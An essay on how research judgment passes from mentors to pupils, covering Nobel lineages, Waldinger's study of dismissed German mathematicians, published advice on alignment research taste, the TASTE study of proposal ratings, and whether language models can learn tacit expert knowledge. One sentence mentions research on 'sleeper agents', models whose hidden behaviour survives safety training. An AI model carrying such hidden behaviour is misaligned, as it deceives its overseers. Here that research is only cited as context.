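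The number of masters also limits how fast a field can grow. If 20 experts each train two people at a time, and training takes five years, the field can have at most 60 experts after five years and 180 after ten. Two-thirds of the 180 would have just finished training. This is a serious constraint in a young field such as AI alignment. If each expert could teach six people at once, as in the reading lessons, there could be 140 experts after five years, but nobody has shown that judgment can be taught equally well in groups.

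Apprenticeship can also leave people with narrow skills. Allan Collins and colleagues observe that a tailor's apprentice seldom has to apply what he has learned to a different kind of work. They add that active readers can learn things "that apprenticeship can never teach", which is a reason to give graduates a textbook as well as a mentor.

Apprentices may copy bad habits along with good ones, especially if, as Polanyi thought, they have to trust a master before they can judge her. *Biomedical doctoral students' research practices when facing dilemmas* reports a randomized test of this, in which doctoral students read scenarios where they could choose a poor research practice. When the supervisor in the scenario did not object to the practice, 40% chose it, compared with 29% of the control group. The true difference could plausibly be anything from zero to 26 percentage points. Reading about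 a postdoc's experience had no detectable effect.

A short story influences students much less than five years in someone's laboratory. The scenarios also described the practice in words, so the students could think about whether it was right. An apprentice is more likely to pick up a habit that nobody has noticed, such as the welder's pause at the start of each seam. Working with more than one master gives him a chance to notice the habit, because a second welder may start without pausing.

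## Do Nobel lineages pass on standards, or do the best students find the best teachers?

The pupils of outstanding scientists do unusually well, as we would expect if people absorb judgment by working every day beside an expert, but there may be other reasons. In *Scientific Elite* (1977), the American sociologist Harriet Zuckerman followed the careers of all the American laureates who won Nobel Prizes in science from 1907 to 1972. She interviewed 41 of the 56 laureates then living in the United States. Many had worked under another laureate, generally before either of them had won, according to *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*. They most valued their masters' standards and sense of which problems mattered, more than any facts or techniques they learned in these years.

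### Krebs and his teachers

The biochemist Hans Krebs won a Nobel Prize in 1953 for discovering a cycle of reactions that cells use to get energy from food. Students often asked him how to win the prize. Krebs (1967) replied in *Cómo se hace un Científico*, the Spanish version of a lecture he gave in England, that he owed his to Otto Warburg, in whose Berlin laboratory he had worked from age 25 to 29. Warburg, who won in 1931, had written much the same about his teacher, Emil Fischer (Nobel Prize 1902). Fischer had been a pupil of Adolf von Baeyer (Nobel Prize 1905). Krebs traced the line back through August Kekulé, Justus von Liebig and Joseph Gay-Lussac to Claude Berthollet, born in 1748. Each teacher and pupil had done research together for years.

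Krebs thought that great teachers mainly teach high standards. People judge themselves by comparison, so a scientist with mediocre colleagues can believe he is excellent, and working beside someone like Warburg corrects this. Krebs also credited Warburg with teaching him to ask the right kind of question and to criticize his own results ruthlessly. He believed that scientists learn how to find a problem that is worth solving and can be solved by working with great scientists, not by reading books. Kekulé recalled a harsher lesson from Liebig, who told him that a chemist must be ready to ruin his health. For years, Kekulé slept only three or four hours a night.

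Krebs thought technique mattered less, because many teachers can teach it, but his own career suggests that he underrated it. According to *Sir Hans Adolf Krebs (1900-81), pioneer of modern medicine* (2009), Warburg taught him to work with thin slices of tissue and to measure the gases they exchange, and Krebs used these methods in all three of his major works.

Krebs also said that great teachers tend to attract good pupils, who learn as much from one another as from the teacher. Krebs's contemporaries in Berlin included two other future laureates, Severo Ochoa and Fritz Lipmann. Michael Polanyi, then still a chemist, worked a few hundred metres away. If the young people in Warburg's laboratory were already exceptional when they arrived, their later success may be weak evidence of how much his teaching mattered.

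### How selection alone could produce a lineage

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 science students will win a Nobel Prize no matter who teaches them. Laureates have places for 200 students, and they spot talent well enough to admit 50 of those 100 future winners.

| Teacher | Students | Future winners | Share who win |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laureate | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Someone else | 9,800 | 50 | 0.5% |

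Suppose teaching has no effect on who wins a Nobel Prize, but the best students tend to find laureates as teachers. Half of all future laureates could then have a laureate as a teacher, even if only 2% of students do. A laureate's student would be 49 times as likely to win as any other student.

Now suppose that the teaching does help and turns 10 of the laureates' other 150 students into winners. If there are enough prizes for everyone, 60 of the 110 winners have had a laureate as a teacher. That share is only slightly higher than before, at 55% instead of 50%, so it is a very poor measure of what teachers contribute.

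Students do some of the selecting too. Most of the laureates Zuckerman interviewed had chosen their masters carefully, usually before the masters won the Nobel Prize, so they could evidently recognize a first-rate scientist without relying on the prize.

Family trees of laureates have the same weakness. Krebs reproduced one headed by von Baeyer with 17 names, all of them prizewinners. The tree leaves out every pupil who won nothing, so it can't be used to work out what proportion succeeded. On Web of Stories, a laureate describes a chart in Liebig's old laboratory at Giessen that traces a large number of prizewinners in chemistry and medicine back to Liebig. He counts himself among the three prizewinning pupils of the Swedish biochemist Hugo Theorell and also among the six of another laureate, Cori, so one prize can be counted in two lineages.

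Academic family trees like these soon merge into one. If every scientist learns from two people, a scientist today has up to 1,024 academic ancestors ten generations back. In Krebs's line a generation lasted about 22 years, so ten generations reach back to roughly 1800, when far fewer people trained scientists. Many of today's scientists, including those who never won a prize, must therefore descend from the same few teachers. If a tree contained 95% of laureates and 94% of other scientists, belonging to it would be almost useless for predicting who wins a Nobel.

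A better analysis tests whether laureates are more closely related to one another than expected by chance. *Mentorship, memory, and honor* reports that laureates have significantly more laureates among their academic ancestors and descendants, and lists this as scientific proof that mentorship influences careers. But laureates would also cluster together in the example above, where teaching had no influence.

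### Mentors who looked the same on paper

To separate teaching from selection, researchers need students who were equally promising but had different teachers. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, looked for them in records of 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They grouped mentors who matched on 11 attributes, including field, publications, citations, number of students and the rank of their university. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize (not necessarily a Nobel) and the others did not. Of the winner's students, they counted only those who had graduated before the prize. They argued that mentors with equal reputations should attract equally good students, so any later difference between the students would point to something the future winners taught.

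Students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves. The figure was 5.7 for those who graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize and could hardly have known it was coming. After adjusting for other differences, such as the students' own citations and whether their mentors belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences, the 5.2 fell to 2.1.

The adjusted figure could be too low, because good teaching may be one reason a student's papers attract citations. It could also be too high, because students know things about a mentor that no database records. Two professors may have identical publication records, but a student who hears them both lecture may notice that one asks better questions. If the most perceptive students choose that professor, they already have some of the judgment later credited to his teaching.

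Other checks suggest that the two groups of students were similar at first. Nearly the same share of each group found first jobs at universities of any given rank. For about ten years after graduating, the future prizewinners' students had weaker records, averaging 28 citations a year against the others' 37. After that, they overtook the other group. This would be expected if they had learned to choose harder problems that took longer to produce results, but patient students may also prefer patient mentors.

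Students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor and coauthored only a small part of their work with them. Ma and colleagues think that prizewinners may pass on what Zuckerman called "tacit information", such as how to select a problem and frame a question, which students can apply to a new subject. If mentors mainly taught facts about a promising topic, the students who stayed with that topic should have done best.

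The result behind this argument applied to students in general, not specifically to those of future prizewinners. Ability could also explain it, since the most original students are probably the most likely both to leave their mentor's topic and to win prizes. The share of joint papers also depends on the length of a career. A student who writes five papers with her mentor and one without him before leaving research has written 83% of her papers with him. If she instead writes 95 without him, the share is 5%, even though they worked together just as closely.

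Later training may matter more than the doctorate. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to the researchers' success than doctoral mentors. That fits Krebs, who already had his medical degree when he joined Warburg. But selection could also be stronger at this stage, because a laboratory head can read applicants' theses and papers before deciding whom to accept.

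### Göttingen loses its mathematicians

The strongest evidence that teachers matter comes from Nazi Germany, where dismissals separated professors from their students without either choosing to part. In April 1933 the new government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most professors. Because of the law, German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematicians with the right to teach, or 18%, by the end of 1934. Those 41 had produced almost half of the profession's output when papers are weighted by citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, while the University of Munich lost none.

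The economist Fabian Waldinger used the dismissals in *Quality Matters* (2010) to measure how professors affect their students. He compared the changes in students' results at each university. Comparing Göttingen's graduates directly with Munich's would have been misleading, because outstanding students commonly moved to Göttingen or Berlin for their doctorates. If results fell further at Göttingen than at Munich, the loss of the professors probably explained the difference.

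Waldinger applied this reasoning to 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938. He rated each department by how often later authors cited its professors' work. Studying in a department rated one standard deviation higher raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and of eventually becoming a full professor by 10 points. These are large effects, since only 24% of all the students published in a top journal and 19% became full professors.

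German students of the time changed universities about once on average, so the result could still reflect selection if the ablest students left Göttingen when their professors did. The persecution of Jewish students doesn't explain the result, which stayed the same when Waldinger excluded them. Access to good laboratories doesn't explain it either, because mathematicians hardly need them. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), students of highly cited supervisors suffered the most harm to their careers.

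It is much less clear what these students had lost. A dismissed professor could no longer criticize a draft or suggest a research problem, but he also couldn't introduce his student to an editor or recommend him for a post in Germany. Some students lost their supervisor halfway through a thesis, which would have set them back even if the supervisor had been a poor one.

A companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that professors did not become less productive when they lost good colleagues from their own department. If standards came simply from being near outstanding people, as Krebs's remarks about comparison might suggest, the professors should have become less productive too. Perhaps they had already absorbed their standards. The study's own explanation is that young researchers depend on their department because they do not yet have a professional network outside it, so students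 may mostly lose contacts.

None of these studies directly measured standards or the choice of problems. Researchers could do so by asking students of eminent and ordinary mentors, before and after their training, which of the same twenty-year-old research proposals deserved funding. The proposals would need to have the names removed and come from outside the students' specialties, so that nobody remembered how they had turned out. If both groups chose equally well before training and one chose better afterwards, that group probably learned something about judging problems, even if its mentors' friends also helped it.

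### Nominations, money and time

Nobel laureates keep the right to nominate for life, and they can use it to support their former pupils. In *Nobelsystemet*, Björk examined Theorell's 1955 prize in medicine. All three of Theorell's nominations that year came from laureates: Krebs, Lipmann and Warburg, in whose laboratory he had worked. Warburg had ranked both Theorell and Krebs among his three best pupils.

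This support was not enough to secure a prize. Warburg first nominated Theorell, then 33, in 1936, but the chemist who assessed the work recommended waiting for firmer results. Theorell won 19 years later, and scientists around the world welcomed the prize. Carl Neuberg, another biochemist in Berlin, never won. The medical committee recommended him twice in the 1920s, but both times the larger body that made the decision preferred somebody else. In 1934 the Nazi regime removed him as director of his institute, and nobody nominated him after that year.

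Krebs raised the suspicion of nepotism in his lecture and answered it with an emphatic "No", arguing that the Nobel committees were honest and took enormous trouble over their choices. But an honest committee can still favour well-connected candidates if more people write to it on their behalf. Krebs himself said there are too few prizes for everyone who deserves one. Suppose that 40 scientists are equally deserving and 10 of them are pupils of laureates. If their teachers' support makes each of the 10 three times as likely to win as each of the others, the pupils will win half the prizes despite being only a quarter of the group.

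The same problem affects the study of matched mentors. A student who graduated ten years before her mentor's prize may win her own ten years after it, when he has the influence to help her. A mentor's influence affects citations less than prizes, and the future prizewinners' students had a smaller advantage in citations, at 1.8 times before adjustment. But part of the difference may arise because prizes are rare, and a modest advantage in ability can produce a large advantage in rare outcomes.

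Well-placed pupils may also get better conditions for research. Zuckerman found that laureates accumulated advantages over their careers, which widened the gap between them and other scientists. Krebs reported that of 18 British scientists who had won since 1950, seven had been working in units of the Medical Research Council, a public funding body, although universities probably employed ten times as many scientists. He thought this was because university staff lost research time to teaching and committees. He wanted young scientists to spend several years after the doctorate only on research, much as he had with Warburg. But the Council could choose whom it employed, so these figures may also reflect selection.

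Which explanation is right matters more to a university or funding body that wants to produce more good scientists than to a student choosing a supervisor, because an eminent supervisor may offer high standards, useful contacts and free time all at once. Either institution could give young researchers more time without finding any great teachers, and a prize committee could ask a wider circle for nominations. But if pupils mainly gain standards, the supply of good teachers limits how many good scientists can be produced, unless somebody finds another way to teach those standards.

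## Can research taste in AI alignment be written down?

Some AI alignment researchers have tried to teach their standards by publishing advice on how to choose and run a project. Their field aims to make AI systems act as people intend, and many of its questions are about systems nobody has built yet or about whether a model is deceiving its users. Researchers may wait years to learn whether they were right, and sometimes they never find out.

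According to *Can we safely automate alignment research*, some alignment work is easier to evaluate because researchers can test it by experiment or check it with formal methods, such as mathematical proof. A researcher who thinks a filter will stop a certain attack can run the attack and find out the same day, but she has no such test if she thinks the field should spend less on filters and more on detecting deception.

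### Skills that improve quickly and skills that don't

In *My Research Process*, Neel Nanda (2025) defines taste as the intuitions and judgments that guide a researcher's open-ended decisions, such as which problem to choose, whether an odd result deserves a closer look, and whether an experiment can distinguish between two explanations. Nanda thinks people mostly learn taste, though talent helps. He compares a new researcher to an untrained neural network, which needs many examples before its guesses improve.

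He divides taste into quick intuition, technical understanding, a view of which problems matter, and enough conviction to keep going after setbacks. He warns that people usually gain confidence long before their judgments are right.

According to Nanda, people improve faster when they get feedback sooner. A researcher may find out within the hour that she misread a graph, but she may not know for months or years that she picked a poor problem. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition therefore hold for much of her daily work but barely for her choice of project. An experienced researcher's hunch that an experiment has a bug deserves more trust than her hunch about which line of research will matter in ten years.

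The published guides cover the quick skills best. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez (2024) gives rough weights to what his strongest collaborators do well. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, and setting the project's direction for 20%, half of which is day-to-day decisions. Clear communication counts for 5%, and everything else for the remaining 5%. He thinks most people could get good at these with 6 to 18 months of practice. A novice can follow much of his advice directly, such as trying an idea by sending 10 to 100 messages to a chat model before training anything, and keeping frequent experiments under about 16 hours so that they can run overnight.

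Perez says he leaves out how to choose a project, and his emphasis reflects the fact that he usually sets the direction for junior collaborators. In the comments on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, a reader asks whether speed still matters so much now that anyone can have an AI agent run the experiments. If it matters less, then speed, the best-documented part of the skill, is losing value.

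Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, tried to write exercises for developing research taste. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he says taste is probably harder to develop than technique, such as training models and programming. His *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) starts from the problem that testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few results a year. In the first exercise, the researcher lists her ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ratings she still disagrees with. She can also watch what happens when somebody else publishes an idea she once had, or ask colleagues why they work on what they do.

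Olah admits that a mentor's rating is worse feedback than a finished project, but a learner can get far more of it. If feedback is right with probability *p* and its mistakes are random, the number of examples a learner needs is roughly proportional to

1 / (2*p* − 1)²

Suppose a finished project correctly shows whether the idea was good 90% of the time, while a mentor's rating is right 60% of the time. A researcher would then need about 16 ratings to learn as much as she would from one project. If she finishes three projects a year, she could learn as much from about 48 ratings, which a mentor could give in an afternoon or two.

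Learning research taste from a mentor's ratings works only if the mentor's mistakes are random. If he always overrates elegant theories, his pupil will learn to overrate them too, and another hundred ratings will only strengthen the habit.

### What keeps each part unspoken

Some taste is tacit because nobody has thought to say it, which Harry Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. Africa (2026), in *Taste = saying things that are obvious*, describes working with Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher whose judgment he greatly admires. Irving has repeatedly told him that he only says what seems obvious. Yet on several projects, the direction Africa had not wanted to pursue turned out to be the important one. An expert who finds a point obvious has no reason to write it down, so someone has to ask. Preetum Nakkiran, one of the people whose suggestions Olah collected, adds that researchers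 almost never put their big-picture goals in papers.

Quick intuition is closer to somatic tacit knowledge. Nanda describes feeling excited when he sees unexpected structure in his data, and uneasy when a result he likes could have another explanation. A reader can understand this description and still feel nothing when she looks at the same data. Interviewers might learn more by asking him about particular results he pursued or ignored, as researchers did with the nurses who could spot infections early.

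Which questions count as interesting depends partly on the research community. In an interview, *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez says that when researchers build a deliberately flawed model to demonstrate some danger, they can hardly use experiments to choose the danger, because the choice depends on what scientists or policymakers would learn from the demonstration. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about this, which partly led to their work on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that safety training failed to remove. Perez also says that working among people with reasonable intuitions draws him towards better problems. Anyone could list the questions that alignment researchers now find interesting, but the list would soon be out of date.

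People also hope to learn things that their mentors don't know. For example, leading researchers disagree about the empirical question of whether a method that works on today's models will work on far more capable ones. This knowledge is missing rather than tacit. A pupil who spends three years with a confident mentor may adopt the mentor's guess and mistake it for expertise.

### The case for mentors

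*A model of research skill* describes two extreme views of how people learn research. On the deferential view, they must spend years inside an old institution, while on the hubristic view, anyone who can think, code and write is ready to start. The guides fall between these views but rely heavily on mentors. Nanda tells learners to predict their mentor's answer before asking a question, work out why the two differed, and then restate the mentor's reasoning in their own words. Perez thinks junior researchers who follow up whatever looks promising will do worse unless a mentor gives them a direction.

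In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety for MATS Research. He concludes in his report that the field's main bottleneck is a shortage of senior people who can supervise junior ones. Organizations with money to hire still turn down promising candidates, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well. He calls research taste perhaps the "most essential and elusive skill to cultivate". Employers expect it to become more valuable within two to five years, as AI takes over more of the technical work they now give to juniors.

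MATS runs a mentoring programme and raises money for it, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Nanda has a similar interest, since he runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and mentors people through MATS, according to his *About Me*. Teichman calls the report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. A reader who asked how well the predictions in the 2024 edition had held up was told that MATS had not formally checked.

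The interviews are good evidence that employers want people with taste and have too few supervisors, but weaker evidence that supervisors pass taste on. Employers told Teichman that they rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a researcher they trust. People with well-known mentors will therefore get more jobs even if the mentors taught them nothing, much as the pupils of Nobel laureates may benefit from their teachers' nominations. Some employers also said that three-month fellowships are often too short for them to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

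A few researchers advise against listening to mentors at all. Christian Szegedy, whom Olah quotes, thinks most of his mistakes came from accepting criticism from mentors he respected, and that people at first dismissed most of his best ideas as useless. Olah sees much truth in this but warns about survivorship bias, since hardly anyone asks for advice from researchers who ignored their mentors and failed.

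### How far do experienced researchers agree?

If mentors share a body of knowledge about what makes a good project, they should often prefer the same proposals. *TASTE* ("The AI Safety Taste Evaluation"; Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested this. The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the fellowship. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, and the team edited these and added some of its own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

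Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence. Four of them judged each proposal, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Random preferences would agree 50% of the time.

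| Judgments | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% (370 comparisons) | 49% (353) |
| Strong confidence | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| Weak or medium confidence | about 52% (294) | about 44% (288) |

Baig and colleagues emphasize that agreement rose from 53% to 68%, but that compares all the judgments before discussion with only the confident ones after it. Agreement across all judgments did not rise. Among confident judgments, it rose from 59% to 68%, but with so few comparisons, a difference that size could easily be due to chance. One researcher made 30 of the 58 confident choices after discussion.

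There is still some reason to think that talking helped. The comparison was with people outside the discussion, so the researchers could not raise the figure just by giving in to their partners. Averaging the partners' original scores without discussion gave only 57%.

The recordings of the discussions help explain why the researchers disagreed. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

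| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how techniques or future AIs will behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, practicality and novelty | 21% |
| One person misread the proposal | 17% |
| One person did not know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how closely a proposal should answer its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The four causes from misreading to unclear instructions make up 37% of the disagreements, and better documents could prevent many of them. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, which experiments might eventually settle. The 21% that came from different weights is harder to resolve, because a group can write down how much it values novelty and a newcomer may understand this but still disagree.

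### Testing the models

To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals on which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. These figures describe clear-cut cases, because the filter removed pairs that looked about equally good, and funders often have to choose between such proposals.

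The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst scored about 41%. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. If all 19 models had guessed at random, the highest score would still have been about 60% on average, so the top score alone is not much evidence of skill. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it used more computation to reason, and it scored 69% on the 74 pairs that came from different questions.

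Those figures imply that it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. In those pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to prefer the one that answered it more closely, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Showing models examples of the researchers' own judgments helped some models but not others. Models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which is a poor substitute for understanding why a proposal was good.

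In the comments on *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their answers and the models had not. One of the study's authors conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their answers. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that either people or models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

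Baig and colleagues also describe an informal trial. In December 2025 they entered two model-written proposals, picked from 40, in the first round of selection for Anthropic's fellowship. The selectors did not know that a model had written them, and nobody noticed. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. The middling rank means little if the selectors agreed with one another as rarely as the researchers in the main study did.

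### Agreement is not success

Even perfect agreement would not show that the researchers were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. If two judges each pick the better proposal with probability *p*, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability

*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

For *A* = 77%, *p* is about 87% or 13%, because judges who are nearly always wrong agree as often as judges who are nearly always right. For *A* = 53%, *p* is 62% or 38%.

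Shared mistakes make agreement even less informative. If a fashionable idea led every researcher to pick the worse proposal in 30 of 100 pairs, and each was right 87% of the time in the other 70, agreement would rise to about 84% while accuracy would fall to 61%. A mentor who passes on such an idea makes pupils agree more with other researchers but choose worse projects.

The danger is real in a small field where many people learn from the same few mentors. The ten researchers in the TASTE study came from just two organizations, one of them MATS. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals with what researchers later publish, but this would not solve the problem, because people can keep publishing work in a fashionable but mistaken direction. Olah's last exercise is a useful precaution. He asks readers to list the ways their own community's taste has been wrong in recent years and to state the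 best case for a rival school's view.

### A trial of guides against mentors

Students already learn from written advice. MAIA, an AI alignment group at MIT, assigns guides by Perez, Nanda and others in its course. A fellowship with more good applicants than mentors could find out what such guides leave out by assigning its junior researchers at random to three groups for six months:

- the published guides and exercises;
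- the guides and a library of several hundred research ideas, with recorded discussions in which experts explain their ratings, and the results of any idea that somebody has tried;
- the guides and an hour a week with a mentor.

Everyone would get the same pay, computing budget and working hours. At the end, each person would see 50 pairs of completed but unpublished experiments and predict which experiment in each pair had worked better. Predictions would be scored against the actual results, so nobody could score well merely by sharing the judges' preferences. If scores typically varied by 8 percentage points from person to person, about 63 people per group would usually be enough to detect a 4-point difference between the groups. The trial would need more people if some mentors were much better than others, and it should use at least 20 mentors so that one or two could not decide the result.

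Skill at choosing projects takes longer to test. The participants could rank other people's proposals, and a funder could pay for a random selection of them, including some that everyone disliked. Two years later, judges who had not seen the rankings would assess what each project had achieved, for instance whether its results still held on newer models. This would cost far more than the predictions, but a funder that already pays for dozens of projects a year could choose a few by lottery.

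The researchers running the trial should also ask the mentors to rank the same proposals. If the mentored group matched their mentors' rankings more closely than the other groups did, but predicted the results of experiments and chose projects no better, the mentors would have passed on little more than their preferences. If the mentored group did choose better, the researchers should check how much of that improvement the library group also showed, because a library can serve far more people than a mentor can.

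## Can machines learn judgment that experts have not written down?

Both machines and junior researchers could learn from a library of rated research ideas. A machine that learns from examples doesn't need stated rules, so training one can test whether experts can pass on knowledge that they cannot put into words. Goldberg showed that this is possible for one narrow task by deriving formulas from clinicians' decisions. Language models, which learn by predicting the next word in a text, can take in a much wider range of examples.

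Suppose an office trains a network on 5,000 of the senior engineer's past reviews, each containing a computer analysis and her verdict. The network might learn that a beam whose ends are free to rotate should not look flat at those ends. It might instead learn that she usually rejected files from one careless subcontractor. Either network could match her verdicts nearly all the time in a test on her old files.

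### What a network can hold without a stated rule

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a real network that labelled photographs of horses correctly, but only because they all carried a watermark. Budding argues that language models can do better and acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990.

Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. A program knows a rule explicitly if the rule is stored in it. A system merely conforms to a rule if its answers fit the rule, however it produces them. For example, the answers of a network that sorts cats from dogs may fit both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat". A system knows a rule tacitly if some structure inside it carries out the rule, although nobody stored the rule there. Davies thought neural networks could not meet his conditions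 for tacit knowledge, but Budding argues that language models can and that preliminary evidence suggests some do.

In one experiment, researchers found where a model represented the location of the Eiffel Tower and edited that representation from Paris to Berlin. The model's answers to related questions changed to match. In one answer, a person walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Because one edit changed many answers, they probably depended on a single structure, which is roughly what Davies required.

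The office could test its network in the same way. If switching off one part made the network miss only beams with the wrong end conditions, the network would probably have learned some of what the engineer knows. The experiment suggests that a model can hold knowledge without a stored rule, but thousands of texts give the Eiffel Tower's location, so it leaves open whether a model can learn what nobody has written down. Budding also notes that philosophers dispute whether such states count as knowledge, since a system might have them without the concepts needed to state the rule. The office can ignore that dispute as long as the network relies on the right cues.

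### Turning an expert's examples into advice

A model that picks up an expert's habits may also be able to describe them. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tried this with mathematics tutoring. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 short exchanges in which a young pupil made a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. GPT-4o then inferred the experts' thinking and wrote it as a series of steps. The researchers compared these steps with a three-step guide that an earlier team had based on cognitive task analysis interviews with four expert tutors.

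They then randomly assigned different guides to people who had never tutored mathematics and asked each person to reply to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and caring they were.

| Guide | Novices | Average points below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Based on interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| Written by the model without examples | 85 | 0.48 |
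| Written by the model from examples, in three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| Written by the model from examples, in any number of steps | 91 | −0.09 |

The last guide scored about half a point higher than the interview-based one. This gain required both the examples and a free choice of format, since the model's three-step guide did no better than the one based on interviews.

The last guide had a clear advantage only in caring, where it brought novices 0.82 points closer to the experts than the interview-based guide did. The difference in usefulness could easily be due to chance. The model's guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of replies opened with something like "Good try". This is a good habit, but experts could surely have described it. The interview-based guide listed encouragement as one option among many.

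The scoring is also a weakness. GPT-4o scored the replies it wrote using its best guide higher than the experts' replies, which may mean that it favours its own style. Eight experienced tutors ranked a sample of replies in much the same order as the model overall (correlation 0.71), but agreed with it less about usefulness (0.54). No pupil received the novices' replies, so Cho and colleagues cannot tell which guide would have helped pupils learn more mathematics. The method is cheap enough for an engineering office to try on its own marked-up reviews, but the number of errors graduates catch would be a better measure of success than how well their comments read.

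### Judgments that scientists form in conversation

The expert tutors at least wrote their replies down. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that scientists form some of their most important judgments in closed conversations that language models never hear. (Thorne is a computer scientist, and this is Harry Collins, the sociologist.) Collins had once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor, who claimed that the standard type of detector could not work. One of them called the paper professionally done, but they all chose not to study it further. Collins and Thorne list eight reasons:

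1. Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
2. Something about the style seemed wrong, in ways that were hard to state.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article or anything similar by him.
6. He had achieved little in science.
7. The paper and the journal drew on the same small circle of authors and citations.
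8. It was a typical crank attack on relativity, a cause that physicists had long since stopped taking seriously.

The first reason comes from Collins's theory, and the physicists gave the others. Collins and Thorne regard nearly all of these judgments as tacit. Physicists learn to make them through years of talking in small groups, and so acquire collective tacit knowledge.

Several items look easier to codify than this suggests. A program could look up the author's record and measure how often the journal's authors cite one another. Collins and Thorne object that nobody could say how much self-citation is too much, but Goldberg's clinicians did not have to state how they weighed each score either. A stronger objection is that a filter based on published text would exclude radical ideas, which begin with almost no literature. Two of the physicists admitted that their own filter carries the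 same risk. Collins and Thorne do not report asking a model to judge the paper, so they give no evidence that a model would do worse.

Scientists' conversations are also becoming easier to record. Collins and Thorne accept that a model placed among physicists might learn from their talk, as Collins did over 45 years, but they see two obstacles. First, scientists control who takes part in their discussions, while a model trained on everyone's speech would learn from cranks as well as experts. Second, physicists serve a long apprenticeship in physics as a whole before they join a specialist group, and a model's training has no such structure.

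Neither obstacle looks permanent, because a laboratory could choose which meetings to record and train the model on general physics first. Collins never served the general apprenticeship, yet most of the specialists who judged his answers could not tell them from a physicist's. Once somebody records the talk, the argument no longer shows that models cannot learn these judgments.

Even so, physicists may not be frank about a colleague's work while being recorded, and the recordings would go out of date, as Collins's own knowledge did. They would also omit anything the group never needs to say. To measure how much the talk adds, researchers could train one copy of a model with the recordings and another without them, then have both predict which of the next year's papers the group will take seriously.

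### A familiar puzzle in an unfamiliar setting

Part of a senior engineer's judgment is noticing when a standard answer does not fit the case. Collins and Thorne tested models for this ability with the Monty Hall puzzle. One of three boxes holds a car, and the other two each hold a goat. A contestant chooses box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers her the chance to switch to B. Box A still has a 1/3 chance of holding the car, so B has a 2/3 chance and she should switch.

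In late April 2025 Collins and Thorne asked 20 models the same question about a game played by the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 recommended switching. Collins and Thorne also asked people, after explaining the original puzzle and its solution. They received 14 replies and discarded four, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the original solution. The other ten all said a survivor might prefer a goat, for its milk or meat. A survivor who wants a goat should keep box A, which has a 2/3 chance of holding one.

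Even if the four discarded replies count as failures, 10 of 14 people identified the point and none of the models did. But the people had just read the ordinary version, which gave them a reason to look for what had changed, whereas the models received only the new question.

Collins and Thorne expect models to pass within a year or two, once people have written about the new version, and they would credit that writing for the improvement. They explain an earlier improvement the same way. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a version with glass doors, which let the contestant see the car, and later it passed. But it also coped perfectly with a version that Collins made up, in which the doors were opaque and the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. If models can only repeat published solutions, ChatGPT should have failed Collins's version, and Collins and Thorne admit that they do not know how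 it succeeded.

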